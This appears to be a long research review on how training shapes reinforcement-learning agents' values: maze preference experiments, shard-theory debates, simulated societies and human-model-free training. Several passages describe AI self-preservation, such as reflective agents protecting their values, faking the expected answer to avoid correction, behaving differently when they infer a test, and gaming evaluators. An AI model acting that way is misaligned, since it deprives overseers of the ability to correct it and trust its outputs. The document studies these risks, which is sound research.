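An agent trained to reach one object might well behave erratically when it has to choose between two. It might choose A over B, B over C and C over A. To check, Brown and Young used the Elo system, best known for rating chess players, which gives each object a score V and predicts the agent's choices from the difference:

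P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If one object scores 400 points more than another, the agent should choose it about 10 times out of 11. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's choices in the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the agent more often reached the object with the higher score. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between, although nothing in training had required this consistency.

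### What the second stage left in place

Brown and Young then averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature, to see how much each agent valued "red" or "cross". Shape usually counted for more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black had the weakest, presumably because the maze walls are black too.

One agent learned first to reach a blue diamond and then, in a second stage, to reach a red cross. After 3 million steps in the second stage, it valued crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither blue nor diamonds had appeared in that stage's goal. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that occurred only in the first goal ended up with a much higher score than it had in agents whose first goal had a different feature in its place.

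A second agent learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross. It ended up valuing the cross shape far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did, while its preference for red grew stronger. The training curves suggest why. Most agents did worse for a while when their goal changed, then recovered quickly, but some had no dip because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. An agent that already heads for red things will reach a red cross and collect the reward without learning anything about crosses. Psychologists call the same effect in animals *blocking*. For example, a rat that has learned that a light comes before food learns little about a tone later added to the light.

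The order of the two goals mattered when they shared a feature. The cross shape often had much less influence when it was in the second goal than in the first. When the goals shared no features, reversing them made no strong difference.

### Predicting preferences from training history

To explain these results, Brown and Young built a small model of what training does to an agent's preferences, which they call *latent policy gradients*. It represents a network of 4.8 million adjustable numbers with only ten, and simulates how training would change them:

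1. Describe each object by a list φ with an entry for each of the ten features (four colours and six shapes). An entry is 1 if the object has the feature and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Give the agent a list w of ten hidden numbers, and calculate the value it puts on an object as v = φ · S w. S is a table that sets how fast each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects others.
3. Convert the value into the chance that the agent reaches the goal when it is the only object in the maze: P = e^v / (1 + e^v).
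4. Simulate a training stage by changing w in 100 small steps, each of which increases P + τH(P). H is the entropy, which is largest when P is 0.5, and τ controls how far the simulated agent falls short of always reaching the goal.
5. Use the resulting w as the starting point for the next stage. After the last stage, predict the choice between objects a and b as P(a) = e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 allows for reaching neither.

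In stages without a distractor, each step changes w in proportion to

(1 − τv) × P × (1 − P) × Sᵀφ

where φ describes the current goal. The last factor, Sᵀφ, points in the direction of the goal's features and any that S links to them. Values in other directions therefore stay as they were, which accounts for the persistence of blue and diamonds. The first factor shrinks to zero as v approaches 1/τ. If the goal already has a high value because of a feature it shares with an earlier goal, training stops before its other features have gained much.

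A simplified calculation reproduces the results above. Suppose the agent learns the values of all features equally fast, the features do not affect one another, every value starts at 0, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1. Each stage then splits the goal's shortfall from 1 equally between its colour and its shape. Training on a red diamond gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamond. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red, so the second stage adds only 0.25 each to red and cross.

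| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The real method fits S, τ and the starting value of w to the agents' behaviour. Together these are 57 numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents. The fitted τ is 0.698, so training in the model stops at a value of about 1.43, where the simulated agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time.

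The fitted table also shows why agents value shape and colour unequally. It implies that an agent that starts from zero and trains on a red cross puts about two thirds of the value on the cross shape and one third on red, while one that trains on a red diamond puts slightly more on red than on the diamond shape. Brown and Young observed the same reversal in their agents. The one trained on the red cross valued shape more, and the one trained on the red diamond valued colour more. By the same calculation, an agent trained on a red diamond also puts some value on circles, which no agent saw in training, because the network treats circles and diamonds as similar.

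### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young measured the error as the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows as the two differ more. They also tested simpler versions of the method that ignore part of the training history.

| Prediction method | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents only |
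|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Treating both stages as simultaneous | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model performed almost as well on agents left out of the fitting, with an error of 0.153. A model that fits feature values directly to each agent's choices, instead of predicting them from training, still has an error of 0.125, so a model that adds up values across features can't reduce the error much further.

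In these mazes, which goals an agent had trained on mattered much more than which came first. Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions much worse, which is good evidence that early training still affects what these agents do, but ignoring only the order makes little difference. The order effects are real but explain little of the variation, and Brown and Young think their model may not capture them fully.

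The model picked the object that an agent preferred in 87.71% of clear cases. When Brown and Young counted only the attempts that reached one of the two objects, the figure was 79.03%. The lower figure is probably fairer to compare with the 89.73% for predictions made from an agent's own other choices.

Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages. They trained each agent with a single random seed, though they argue that the large number of similar combinations partly makes up for this. Other maze experiments found that agents from the same training procedure can differ a lot in which colour they pursue, so the model's forecast for any one agent is less reliable than the overall pattern. The model also rests on the assumption that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This works for red crosses, but it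 would not work for a goal such as keeping a promise, whose value is hard to split into separate features.

### From coloured shapes to people

The agent's continued preference for the blue diamond is only limited evidence that early preferences survive later training. In the stages without distractors, the agent never encountered a blue diamond while it was learning to reach the red cross. Pursuing blue things or diamonds therefore never reduced its reward, and nothing in the second stage could have removed the preference. When the company adds workers, it can do better by making the old behaviour lose reward.

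The model covers this case too. When the maze contains a distractor, the direction of the update becomes

(1 − P_goal) × Sᵀφ_goal − P_distractor × Sᵀφ_distractor

The second term lowers the value of the distractor's features, and it grows as the agent goes for the distractor more often. An old goal that reappears as a distractor should therefore lose value, at least in the features it does not share with the new goal. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained without distractors, its error on agents trained with distractors was 0.154, about the same as when they fitted it to the whole set.

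What the cart learns about people therefore depends heavily on how they enter the second stage. Suppose the first stage has taught the cart to value the delivery pad at 1, and in the second stage a worker always stands at the pad to receive the crate. In the simplified calculation, the pad already accounts for the full value of the goal, so the worker gains none. The cart drives to the pad whether or not the worker is there. If the company had reversed the stages, the pad and the worker would have gained 0.5 each in the first stage. Training with the pad alone would then have raised the pad to 1 and left the worker at 0.5. These values measure only whether a worker attracts the cart, which is far from caring about the worker, but they show how an old heuristic can keep a new one from forming.

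Suppose instead that workers sometimes block the shortest route and the cart loses 10 for hitting one. Following the old heuristic now often leads to a large penalty, so the updates can correct it. With enough attempts, the cart will probably learn to go around workers. It will not learn to stop for a raised hand unless its reward in some attempts also depends on doing so.

The fourth premise therefore needs a condition. Early heuristics tend to keep influencing an agent's behavior where following them does not reduce its reward in later training. Brown and Young add that much longer training might weaken the influence of earlier goals. Their two stages were equally long, but a company could make the stage with people many times longer than the one without. The results are still evidence against expecting a short stage with people to overwrite everything learned earlier.

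People are also much harder to learn about than a new colour or shape. A red cross looks the same in every maze and the agent only has to reach it, whereas workers look different from one another, react to the cart and want different things at different times. If people were introduced in a late stage of training, the agent could learn only the most easily recognised sign of a person, such as a yellow vest, and still earn high reward.

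### Too complex too fast

The company might avoid the problem of early habits by training the cart in a busy warehouse from the start. But if designers raise the complexity too quickly, which is the other half of Steiner's dilemma, he expects training to fail or, more probably, to produce unintended heuristics.

A reader of *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* could see why training might fail in this case, but asked why it would produce the wrong heuristics. Steiner answered with an extreme example in which someone learns chess by playing only against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, and gets a reward for each piece they capture. They will learn to make trades that win pieces in the short term, but they will still lose the game.

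If capturing a piece earns 1 and losing one carries no penalty, the learner gains by taking a defended pawn with its queen, even though Stockfish takes the queen on the next move. This reward leaves out winning, but adding a large reward for winning would hardly help. If a beginner had a one in a million chance of beating Stockfish in each game, the beginner would have about a 99% chance of winning none of 10,000 games. If it won none, the learner would turn out exactly the same with the extra reward as without it, by the proof about two reward functions that agree on everything that happens in training.

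Steiner also described the problem more generally. An environment that is too hard for an agent to get around in shrinks its "effective" training distribution, because the agent only experiences the part it can reach. This makes the two halves of the dilemma similar. A cart in an empty warehouse cannot learn how its reward depends on people, and a cart that can barely drive may never get into the situations in a busy warehouse that would reveal this.

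For example, suppose the cart gains 1 for a delivery and loses 10 for hitting a worker. It starts in the busy warehouse unable to drive well, so it delivers the crate in 5% of attempts and hits someone in 10%. Driving then earns 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 on average, while staying parked earns 0. Training will push the cart towards staying parked, and once it hardly moves, it has few chances to learn to go around people. If the company reduced the penalty to 0.1, driving would earn 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. The cart would then learn to drive, but it would have little reason to take a long detour around anyone. The company wanted neither habit, even though both earn more than the cart's initial driving.

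The usual remedy is a curriculum that starts with easy tasks. But if the easy tasks have no people in them, the cart's first habits will again take no account of people.

However, easy tasks can include people. The company could put a single worker on the original strip of three squares and reward the cart for waiting until the worker steps aside. That environment is about as simple as the empty strip, and its reward depends on a person from the start. Steiner writes as though simple environments have no people in them, which is true of most existing ones, but simplicity doesn't require it.

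### Is there a zone in the middle?

Turner doubted that there is a single scale with a good zone in the middle and bad zones on either side. He called the idea an interesting way to frame the problem but didn't think it settled it. The strip with one worker supports his doubt. Designers can independently vary how hard the driving is, how many people are present, how realistically they behave and how the reward depends on them. A curriculum could therefore be simple in every respect except the one that teaches the agent about people.

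But having more options does not tell the designers which ones work. Turner's more ambitious reply was that shard theory might not need much more research, because value formation may be easy and robust. Agents might pick up many values under a wide range of training plans, and many of those values might involve caring about humans. Steiner asked how anyone would find out whether this was true. Anyone who claims that most choices of curriculum turn out fine needs evidence for the claim before relying on it.

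Turner answered that a method can work without anyone knowing that it will. He agreed that high confidence would require more information, and objected only to the claim that the plan would fail without further research. He said he didn't know whether he knew how to solve alignment, and that this differed from not knowing how to solve it. Steiner admitted that he had been vague about this difference, then said explicitly that he thinks simply going ahead would fail, even if alignment by shard theory is easy in the way he finds plausible.

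His reason is that a plan is robust only to certain variations. Alignment would have to be robust to the mistakes designers are likely to make, which depend on the concepts they use to think about the problem. A good theory would make the important choices obvious and hard to get badly wrong, but without one, designers will probably get some of them wrong enough that the method fails. Steiner writes that this lowers the chance of success exponentially. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a plan depends on ten independent choices and designers have a 90% chance of getting each one right, they have about a 35% chance of getting all ten right. With twenty choices, the chance falls to about 12%.

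The calculation depends on every choice being essential, and one commenter, a self-described big fan of shard alignment, thought that few of them were. The commenter agreed with most of Steiner's objections but did not think they were fatal. They argued that if the aim is to keep AI from killing everyone, basically any set of human-friendly values would do, and designers should very easily find something that points in roughly the right direction. Designers could then work out finer questions, such as which people or groups the agent practises on, as they went along. The exception is when AI improves too suddenly for people to correct mistakes. Even then, the commenter thought, solving the basic safety problems would probably let people slow development enough to continue.

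A lower standard of friendliness is easier to meet. It also makes Steiner's questions about ethical dilemmas less urgent, because an agent that handles them imperfectly might still be safe to live with. But it does not help with an agent trained without people, because the reward does nothing to make that agent even roughly friendly. The commenter's confidence therefore depends on a curriculum that includes people, or on friendly values coming from somewhere other than the reward.

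It is also hard to judge whether an agent's values point in "roughly the right direction". A cart that values being near workers has learned a value that refers to people and might seem friendly, but it could follow them around and get in their way. Brown and Young's model also suggests that a value learned late may stay weak if older ones already earn the reward. Steiner did not answer this part of the comment directly, but the question he asked Turner applies here too. Designers would still need a way to find out whether the agent's values were friendly enough before it could do harm.

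### When an agent protects the values it has

Plans to correct an agent during training assume that it will remain correctable. According to Steiner's account of lock-in, an agent stops being correctable when it becomes reflective and begins to protect its values. In the diamond plan, for instance, the agent avoids any update that it expects to lead to fewer diamonds.

The same reasoning applies to goals other than diamonds. A cart that mainly wants deliveries and understands its own training could foresee that a new stage with workers would make it slower and more cautious, so it would prefer to avoid that stage. If the cart can already think this way by the end of the empty stage, people are being introduced too late. This supports the fourth premise for a second, quite different reason. The maze agents kept their old preferences because training did not act against them, but a reflective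 agent might keep its preferences even if training did act against them.

Soon after Turner published the diamond plan, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that it would fail well before the agent could protect anything worth having. He expected that training focused on diamonds would never teach the agent to think. If the designers moved it to environments where it had to think to succeed, the rewards would encourage goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even a goal connected with diamonds would probably come with many similar ones, such as a taste for glittering things or for stones cut in a certain style.

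Soares's main objection is that once the agent starts to reflect, what happens to this mixture depends heavily on how the agent resolves conflicts among its goals. He gives examples from people. Most people care about others enough that they probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand of them one after another, but people can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might conclude that they should care more about distant strangers, or that they need not care so much about the people in front of them. The stronger feeling also doesn't necessarily win. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but the unease may be what survives reflection.

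Turner replied that his curriculum already included tasks that require thought, such as chess and difficult mazes. He saw no great harm in an agent that valued understanding the world, provided it also valued diamonds. He agreed that the agent might form the wrong concept of a diamond, and called this one of his main worries, but thought fairly simple measures could deal with it. On reflection, he accepted that the process looks sensitive and needs much more serious work, perhaps including a mathematical theory of how coalitions of values behave. He still thought the basic argument was strong, namely that if the diamond shard strongly influences how the agent settles its values, it will weigh against any settlement that leads to no diamonds.

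He also expected many conflicts between shards to end in something like trade. An agent that wants both diamonds and staples could make each from the resources best suited to it, which would benefit both shards. He thought a shard is in danger mainly when it directly opposes other powerful shards and has little influence over the agent's reflection. A person's enjoyment of mocking rivals fits this description, because it conflicts with their kindness and sense of fairness and they would not defend it on reflection.

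Neither of them tested these predictions, and they disagree partly about how much of an agent's final values can be predicted from their strength before reflection. A reader of the exchange suggested that the winning shards would be the ones most closely tied to the machinery that does the reflecting. These might be shards for gaining knowledge or power, since planning is constantly used to gain both. The reader contrasted an urge to eat ice cream whenever it is in sight with a belief that eating ice cream is morally valuable in itself. People have the urge but would not build their ideal life around it. The reader expected many safety properties to resemble the urge, and the agent to plan around them as it would around any other obstacle.

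This counts against adding people late. If the cart has spent most of its training on deliveries, its planning has developed to serve deliveries, and its concern for workers may be active only when one is nearby. On the reader's account, such a concern would have little influence once the cart began to reflect. On Turner's account, it has a better chance, because going around workers rarely prevents a delivery and the two values could coexist. But he too thinks that a shard must influence the agent in many situations, including during reflection, to be sure of surviving. Soares's example of the quiet unease leaves open the possibility that a weak concern for people would win, but it gives designers no reason to rely on that.

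Another reader proposed also training the agent while it reflects on its own values. Designers would prompt this reflection and reward the agent for reaching the conclusion they wanted. For example, they would reward the cart for deciding that workers matter more than deliveries. This could connect concern for people with the agent's planning before its values settle. But an agent that already understood its training could give the expected answer to avoid being changed, so the designers would have to start before it gained that understanding.

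Steiner doubts that anyone knows how to time this. He thinks there is surely some way, in principle, to make the right shards form before the values lock in, but he sees no guarantee that researchers will find it soon enough. He considers this problem less ready for research than the study of curricula, and possibly a reason to look for another approach.

The commenter who would accept any friendly values thought Steiner had overstated lock-in, since they themselves reflect and pursue goals, yet still change their moral views when they learn something new. Steiner replied that what works out well in a human need not happen by default in a reinforcement learning agent. The commenter also thought their own empirical work might help people understand reflection better. Steiner welcomed such research but said he would be surprised if it could already predict when an agent will start acting to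 preserve its goals.

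## Training with simulated people, or deliberately without any

The warehouse company could include a worker in the cart's first training environment, but that worker would be a few lines of code, and the company wants a cart that treats real people well. Some researchers hope that an agent that learns to care about simulated agents will care about humans too. Others would rather leave people out of training, because an agent that knows nothing about people is poorly equipped to deceive or manipulate them.

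### Helping after the reward stops

An agent can learn to help a simulated partner if it gets rewards for helping, but it may stop when the rewards stop. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied this problem with a learner and a "caregiver" whose only role is to give rewards. The learner moves around a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles and loses 0.045 in reward for each step forward. When it reaches a green square, the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4.

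While the caregiver is there, a four-step trip earns 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22. After the caregiver leaves, the same trip earns −0.18, while turning on the spot has no penalty. An ordinary agent trained for 6,000 episodes soon stopped going to the green square once the caregiver had left.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's remedy is a second network, the *internal social reward model*. It learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the state and the agent's action, and its predictions replace the reward when the caregiver is away:

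utility = environment's reward + P × caregiver's reward + (1 − P) × predicted reward

P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With this addition, the agent kept reaching green squares as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. In a harder test, agents that had trained with one obstacle practised for another 6,000 episodes among five, with only their own predictions as reward. They did significantly better than agents that had stopped learning, and about as well as agents that the caregiver still rewarded. Predicting the reward for one action is easier than choosing a whole sequence of actions, so the reward model may still work in a new grid where the policy does not.

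In another version, a boulder blocks the path of a second, green player. The learner can pick up the boulder and put it elsewhere, and the caregiver rewards the learner when the green player reaches its goal. The green player is scripted to walk to the goal if there is a path and stand still otherwise. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, agents without the internal model stopped helping, while agents with it kept clearing the path in newly generated grids.

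An agent can therefore keep helping after the rewards for helping stop, but this one was trained with only one kind of partner. A caregiver who wanted it to help everyone would have given the same rewards as one who wanted it to help only green players, so both would have produced the same agent. That agent might not move a boulder for a blue player, and a human differs from the green player far more than a blue player does.

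What the caregiver rewards also matters. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver might find it more natural to reward the learner for moving the boulder, since the learner's part is then finished. Without some further way to interpret the reward, the learner would conclude that moving boulders is the goal.

They also tested incomplete internalisation by training the reward model on a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the agent's predicted rewards rose while it reached fewer goals. In one example, it travelled in loops without ever reaching the green square. A small error is enough to cause this. If the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.1 for turning in a certain square, an agent that turns there for all 20 steps of an episode collects 2, while five trips to the green square at 0.22 each would give it only 1.1.

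More data makes such errors rarer. Each time the number of rewards the model learned from doubled, its squared error fell about tenfold. However, this error was measured only on grids like those in training.

### Cannell's simulated societies

A far more ambitious plan, from Jacob Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), is to raise agents in whole simulated societies. *Empowerment* is, roughly, an agent's ability to influence its own future. Researchers measure it by how much information an agent's actions carry about what it will later observe. In a fully predictable world, this equals log₂ of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A worker at a crossing who can walk to any of four places has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If a badly parked crate leaves only one way out, the worker has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A cart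 that valued the worker's empowerment would move the crate without having to know where the worker wanted to go.

Cannell's agent develops in four steps:

1. It begins by pursuing its own empowerment, which gives it a reason to explore and gain skills.
2. It grows up among other agents and has to predict them in order to cooperate and compete. This teaches it what they want.
3. The designers connect its model of what others want, or of what would empower them, to its own goals.
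4. By the end of its development, it has changed from a selfish agent into an altruistic one.

Cannell thinks the second step takes almost no extra work in a social environment. The third is harder, because nobody can predict where in the network the model of other agents' wants will form, or when. He believes evolution solved a similar problem with crude inborn detectors. A newborn's brain responds to anything that looks like a smiley face, and that response is enough to locate the much better face recognition that develops later, because the two are active at the same times. For AI, designers would train some early agents in simulation, search their networks for the part that represents the interests of others, and reuse a trimmed copy as the crude detector in later agents.

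The fourth step must be well timed. An agent that becomes altruistic too early may learn poorly or misunderstand others, and one that becomes altruistic too late may already be powerful and selfish. Designers face much the same difficulty with Steiner's lock-in. Cannell cites a 2021 study by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques as evidence that agents can learn to empower others in simple environments, but he notes that those agents avoided the problem in step three because they had no complex learned model of the world.

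Designers would test each design in a *simbox*, a simulated world whose inhabitants have no concept of a computer. Magic replaces technology, so an agent can gain great power without learning anything that suggests it is in a simulation. Human judges score how the agent treats the other inhabitants. The scores never reach the agent, so it cannot learn to please the judges. In the final test, the most powerful agent can either die to bring all the others back to life, or keep its power and leave them dead. Cannell worries more about religion than about escape, because an agent that expects a god to reward kindness after death has a selfish reason to be kind, which the judges could mistake for altruism.

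An agent raised among simulated villagers might not recognise humans as the same sort of beings. Cannell partly answers this concern, because he does not plan to release the agents from the simulation. Developers would use the simbox to test a design, then train a new agent with that design in the real world, where it could learn about humans directly. In later discussion, he argued that a good design works across very different worlds. He said that the human genome has changed little in 2,000 years and that empathy works about as well now as it did then.

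This is fair evidence that altruism can survive new technology, but weaker evidence about new kinds of beings, because the people humans care about have always been human. In step three, the final design also reuses a detector from agents that modelled villagers. If real people do not activate it, the designers will have connected the agent's goals to the wrong part of its network. Cannell's own theory allows for this, since he mentions imprinting as a failure that occurs when early experience is too unlike what an inborn detector evolved for, as when a newly hatched gosling follows a person.

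Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022) found "a fair amount of promise" in the plan but expected it to fail by default, because computing costs would make it uncompetitive or developers would release an agent after too little testing. A small simulated village might reveal a psychopath, but testing how an agent treats outsiders requires a larger population. An agent may be less ambitious in a world with few resources than it would be in ours, and if resources appear vast, it may try to build a planet-sized computer, which the simulation cannot support. The blogger also doubted that designers could easily reproduce the inborn nudges behind human altruism, which may have taken half a billion years to evolve.

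The most serious difficulty may be that the test is useful only if the other agents in the simulation are intelligent and humanlike, so the designers would need humanlike minds before they could begin. A reader of the review raised this problem and thought that solving it would require uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer. Cannell suggests that the simplest simbox could be a text game run by a language model, and such a model could also play the villagers. But it would have learned to do so from human writing, so the agent's regard for others would still depend on human data.

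In a discussion of *Closing the feedback loop on AI safety research*, a commenter noted that an AI being tested in a simulation could infer that it was in one and behave differently there. Keeping computers out of the simulated world makes this less likely, but then the test covers only agents that have never heard of simulations, and the agent trained for release would very probably know about them.

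### Practising on many kinds of mind

Instead of teaching an agent to care about particular simulated beings, designers could teach it to work out what anyone wants. A participant in an online discussion of alignment proposed a virtual environment full of artificial agents with different values. The learner would practise on them until it had a general ability to learn values. Then it would meet humans, or perhaps read human writing, and learn their values before it acted in the real world. The training reward could be written as

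reward = average over artificial agents of v(what happens after the learner acts)

where v is whatever the artificial agent in question wants. The learner has to discover v by watching.

Varying what the agents want addresses one weakness of the experiment with the green player. If one agent wants red crates by the door and the next wants the door kept clear, a learner with a fixed goal will do badly with at least one of them, so training favours the rule "do what this agent wants".

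Another participant objected that the skill might not extend to human values. A calculation with invented numbers shows how it could fail. Suppose every artificial agent in training does what it wants 999 times out of 1,000. The learner then watches a worker who wants to wear a helmet but forgets it on 3 days out of 10. It considers two explanations. Either the worker wants the helmet and makes mistakes at the usual rate, or the worker doesn't care and wears it half the time at random:

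wants the helmet: 0.001³ × 0.999⁷ ≈ 0.000000001

doesn't care: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

The learner concludes, at odds of about a million to one, that the worker doesn't care about the helmet. If it assumed a realistic error rate of 0.3, the same ten days would favour the conclusion that the worker wants the helmet, by a factor of about 2.3. The learner reasons correctly in both cases, but in the first it relies on a false assumption about the worker's mind, one that was true of every mind it had encountered before.

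The designers could add forgetful agents and hold some kinds of agent back from training to test whether the skill extends to them. Success would be evidence that the skill extends to unfamiliar artificial agents. Whether it extends to humans would still depend on whether the designers had varied the right things, and people also change their minds and want things on behalf of one another. The proposer suggested checking whether the learner could reproduce the neural network of the agent it had observed. Designers can compare the learner's answer with the real network when the agent is artificial, but the proposer conceded that the check would be hard to carry out on humans and that a deceptive system might pass it.

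### The case for leaving people out

All these plans try to give an agent an accurate understanding of people. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), argue that this understanding is itself a source of danger. They use "human model" to mean a system's model of how people judge things, such as whether people would approve of an outcome, as distinct from what people would actually want on reflection. They observe that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Steiner treats the same fact as a problem.

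Their main argument concerns checking a system's work. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its public transport, and experts review the design. Let 80% of the AI's designs be good, and let the experts approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability

0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02) ≈ 97%

Now suppose the AI has learned what the experts look for, so that 90% of its bad designs win approval too. The probability becomes

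0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 80%

which is what the city knew before it hired the experts. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past exams instead of the subject. Leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. If the city rejects bad designs and has engineers adjust the AI each time, the process still favours designs that fool the experts. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only between versions of the system and not each time the system searches for a design.

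They also think human models make software errors more dangerous. A mistake that reverses the sign of an AI's objective is likely to do far more harm if the objective describes human preferences than if it describes puzzles. A system that can predict people accurately is also close to being able to manipulate them. If it serves human values, others can control it by threatening those values. Finally, a detailed enough model of a person might itself have experiences that matter morally. This worry applies even more to Cannell's villages, and he suggests avoiding or faking pain in them where possible and storing their inhabitants for later revival.

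### Would such an agent know about Earth?

These advantages last only while the agent knows nothing about people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) consider a related question about a system that learns to imitate humans by predicting what they would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that a very good predictor might contain a goal-directed part, a *subagent*, that decides what to think about in order to predict well. Since control over humanity would help with most goals, the subagent might try to gain it.

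Cohen and Hutter argue that the subagent must model Earth, because it helps to predict humans, who live there, but that it need not model how *its actions affect* Earth. They compare two models it might form. In Model N, its choices affect only the computation that produces the next prediction. In Model M, they also affect a physical computer and, through it, the outside world. Both models fit the subagent's whole experience, because none of its choices has yet had an outside effect that was visible before the computation finished. The subagent will probably adopt Model N because it is simpler, and under that model none of its choices can give it control of anything outside the computation.

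Cohen and Hutter argue that model M is more complex because it needs an additional rule for inserting each possible action into one particular computer on the modelled Earth. Earth contains only the actions that the subagent really takes, but to make a choice, the subagent must also compare actions that it will never take. This is their answer to the possible objection that any good model of Earth already includes the computer, so leaving out the subagent's influence would take extra work.

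The simple reply works better for an agent trained by reward in empty mazes than for one trained to imitate humans. Nothing the maze agent observes depends on Earth, so it can predict its whole world without modelling Earth or its own effect on Earth. This holds only while the simulation is closed. Once one of the agent's actions has a visible effect outside the simulation, as happens on the warehouse cart's first day in a real building, Model N no longer fits its experience.

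### Putting such an agent to work

An agent without human models would be most useful for tasks that designers can specify completely without mentioning people. Kumar and Garrabrant give proving theorems and making materials atom by atom as examples. A program can check a proof, so the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion. Someone else has suggested keeping such an agent in a sandbox, where safety researchers could study it, and selling the art and games it makes after checking them for dangerous content. But an agent that knew nothing about people would have little idea what they enjoy, and if its owners kept the versions whose games sold best, they would gradually select for knowledge of customers.

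Other tasks also contain information about people. As Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge, even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer, and a transport system is for human passengers. City planners could represent passengers' needs with numbers, such as a maximum walking distance to each stop. The AI would then satisfy only those requirements, so if the planners forgot wheelchair users, it might put every platform at the top of a staircase. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that explicit specifications tend to leave out things people care about, and that nobody yet knows how to turn vague wishes into correct specifications automatically without modelling humans. Even with a perfect theorem prover, its owners would still have to work out how to use it to bring about a good future.

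An agent that knows nothing about people becomes dangerous once its actions affect them. The gem robot cannot manipulate a person standing in its way, but it also has no reason to avoid driving into them. Designers can limit the harm without giving the robot a model of humans, by penalising large side effects or making it easy to interrupt. Kumar and Garrabrant favour more research of this kind, but note that side-effect penalties make most sense for agents that act directly in the world, and that such agents probably need to model humans anyway.

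Avoiding human models also limits oversight. Garrabrant later discussed the subject with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, in a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). The main argument against avoiding human models is that people could make an agent much safer by supervising how it thinks, but an agent supervised this way is likely to learn about its supervisors.

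Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether a system will model humans, and then either model them very well or not at all. A cart that trains in empty simulations and then keeps learning among workers follows neither approach. It starts work without a model of people and builds one on the job, while its reward still depends only on deliveries. Learning to predict the workers also makes it better able to get them out of its way.

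## Agents that start from models of human data

Developers of the most capable recent agents first trained a network to predict enormous amounts of human text, a stage called *pretraining*, and only then trained it by reward. Such a network can generate text that describes a warehouse worker and explains what a raised hand means and why a cart should stop for one. If the company built its cart's controller on a network like this, the cart would have concepts of people before its first delivery. This is the strongest objection to applying Steiner's argument to current systems.

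Steiner's own plan does start from a learned model of the world, but *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* describes it only as "some unsupervised model of sensory data". Such a model could be trained on little more than video from a robot's cameras. Human writing contains far more than that video would about what people want and how they judge one another.

### What pretraining changes

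In the toy model, the gem robot ranked routes by a × gems collected + b × moves + c × people driven through. When the robot started from random weights, c began near zero and stayed there because the training levels contained no people. If the designers instead build the robot on a language model that generates a plan for each trip, c might start at −5. People who write about crossing a room rarely describe trampling someone, so a model trained to predict their writing will seldom generate a plan that does so. The short route through the person then scores 0.6 − 5 = −4.4 and the detour scores 0.2, so the robot takes the detour even though its reward has nothing to do with people.

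The proof about two reward functions still holds, so adding a penalty for hitting people would not affect training in levels without people. But the robot now starts with some regard for people, and how it treats them later depends on how much of that regard remains after training.

In the toy model, practice at collecting gems doesn't affect c. A real network uses the same weights for many purposes, so an update that improves gem collecting can also change how the robot responds to people. Weight decay could change this too. If it removed 0.1% of c at each update and nothing counteracted it, c would shrink from −5 to −0.4 in about 2,500 updates, and the robot would then take the short route.

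### Attaching values to existing concepts

Turner's hopes for the diamond plan depend on concepts the network forms before it receives any reward. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he expects the network to have a concept of diamonds to the extent that the *natural abstractions hypothesis* is true, meaning that the structure of the world leads very different learners to form many of the same concepts. He thinks a diamond concept is more likely still because the network also imitates people, who use their own concept of a diamond to decide what to do. Human text can similarly help a network learn concepts relevant to human values. Its writers often make decisions that depend on harm, promises or consent, and a network needs something like those concepts to predict what they will write.

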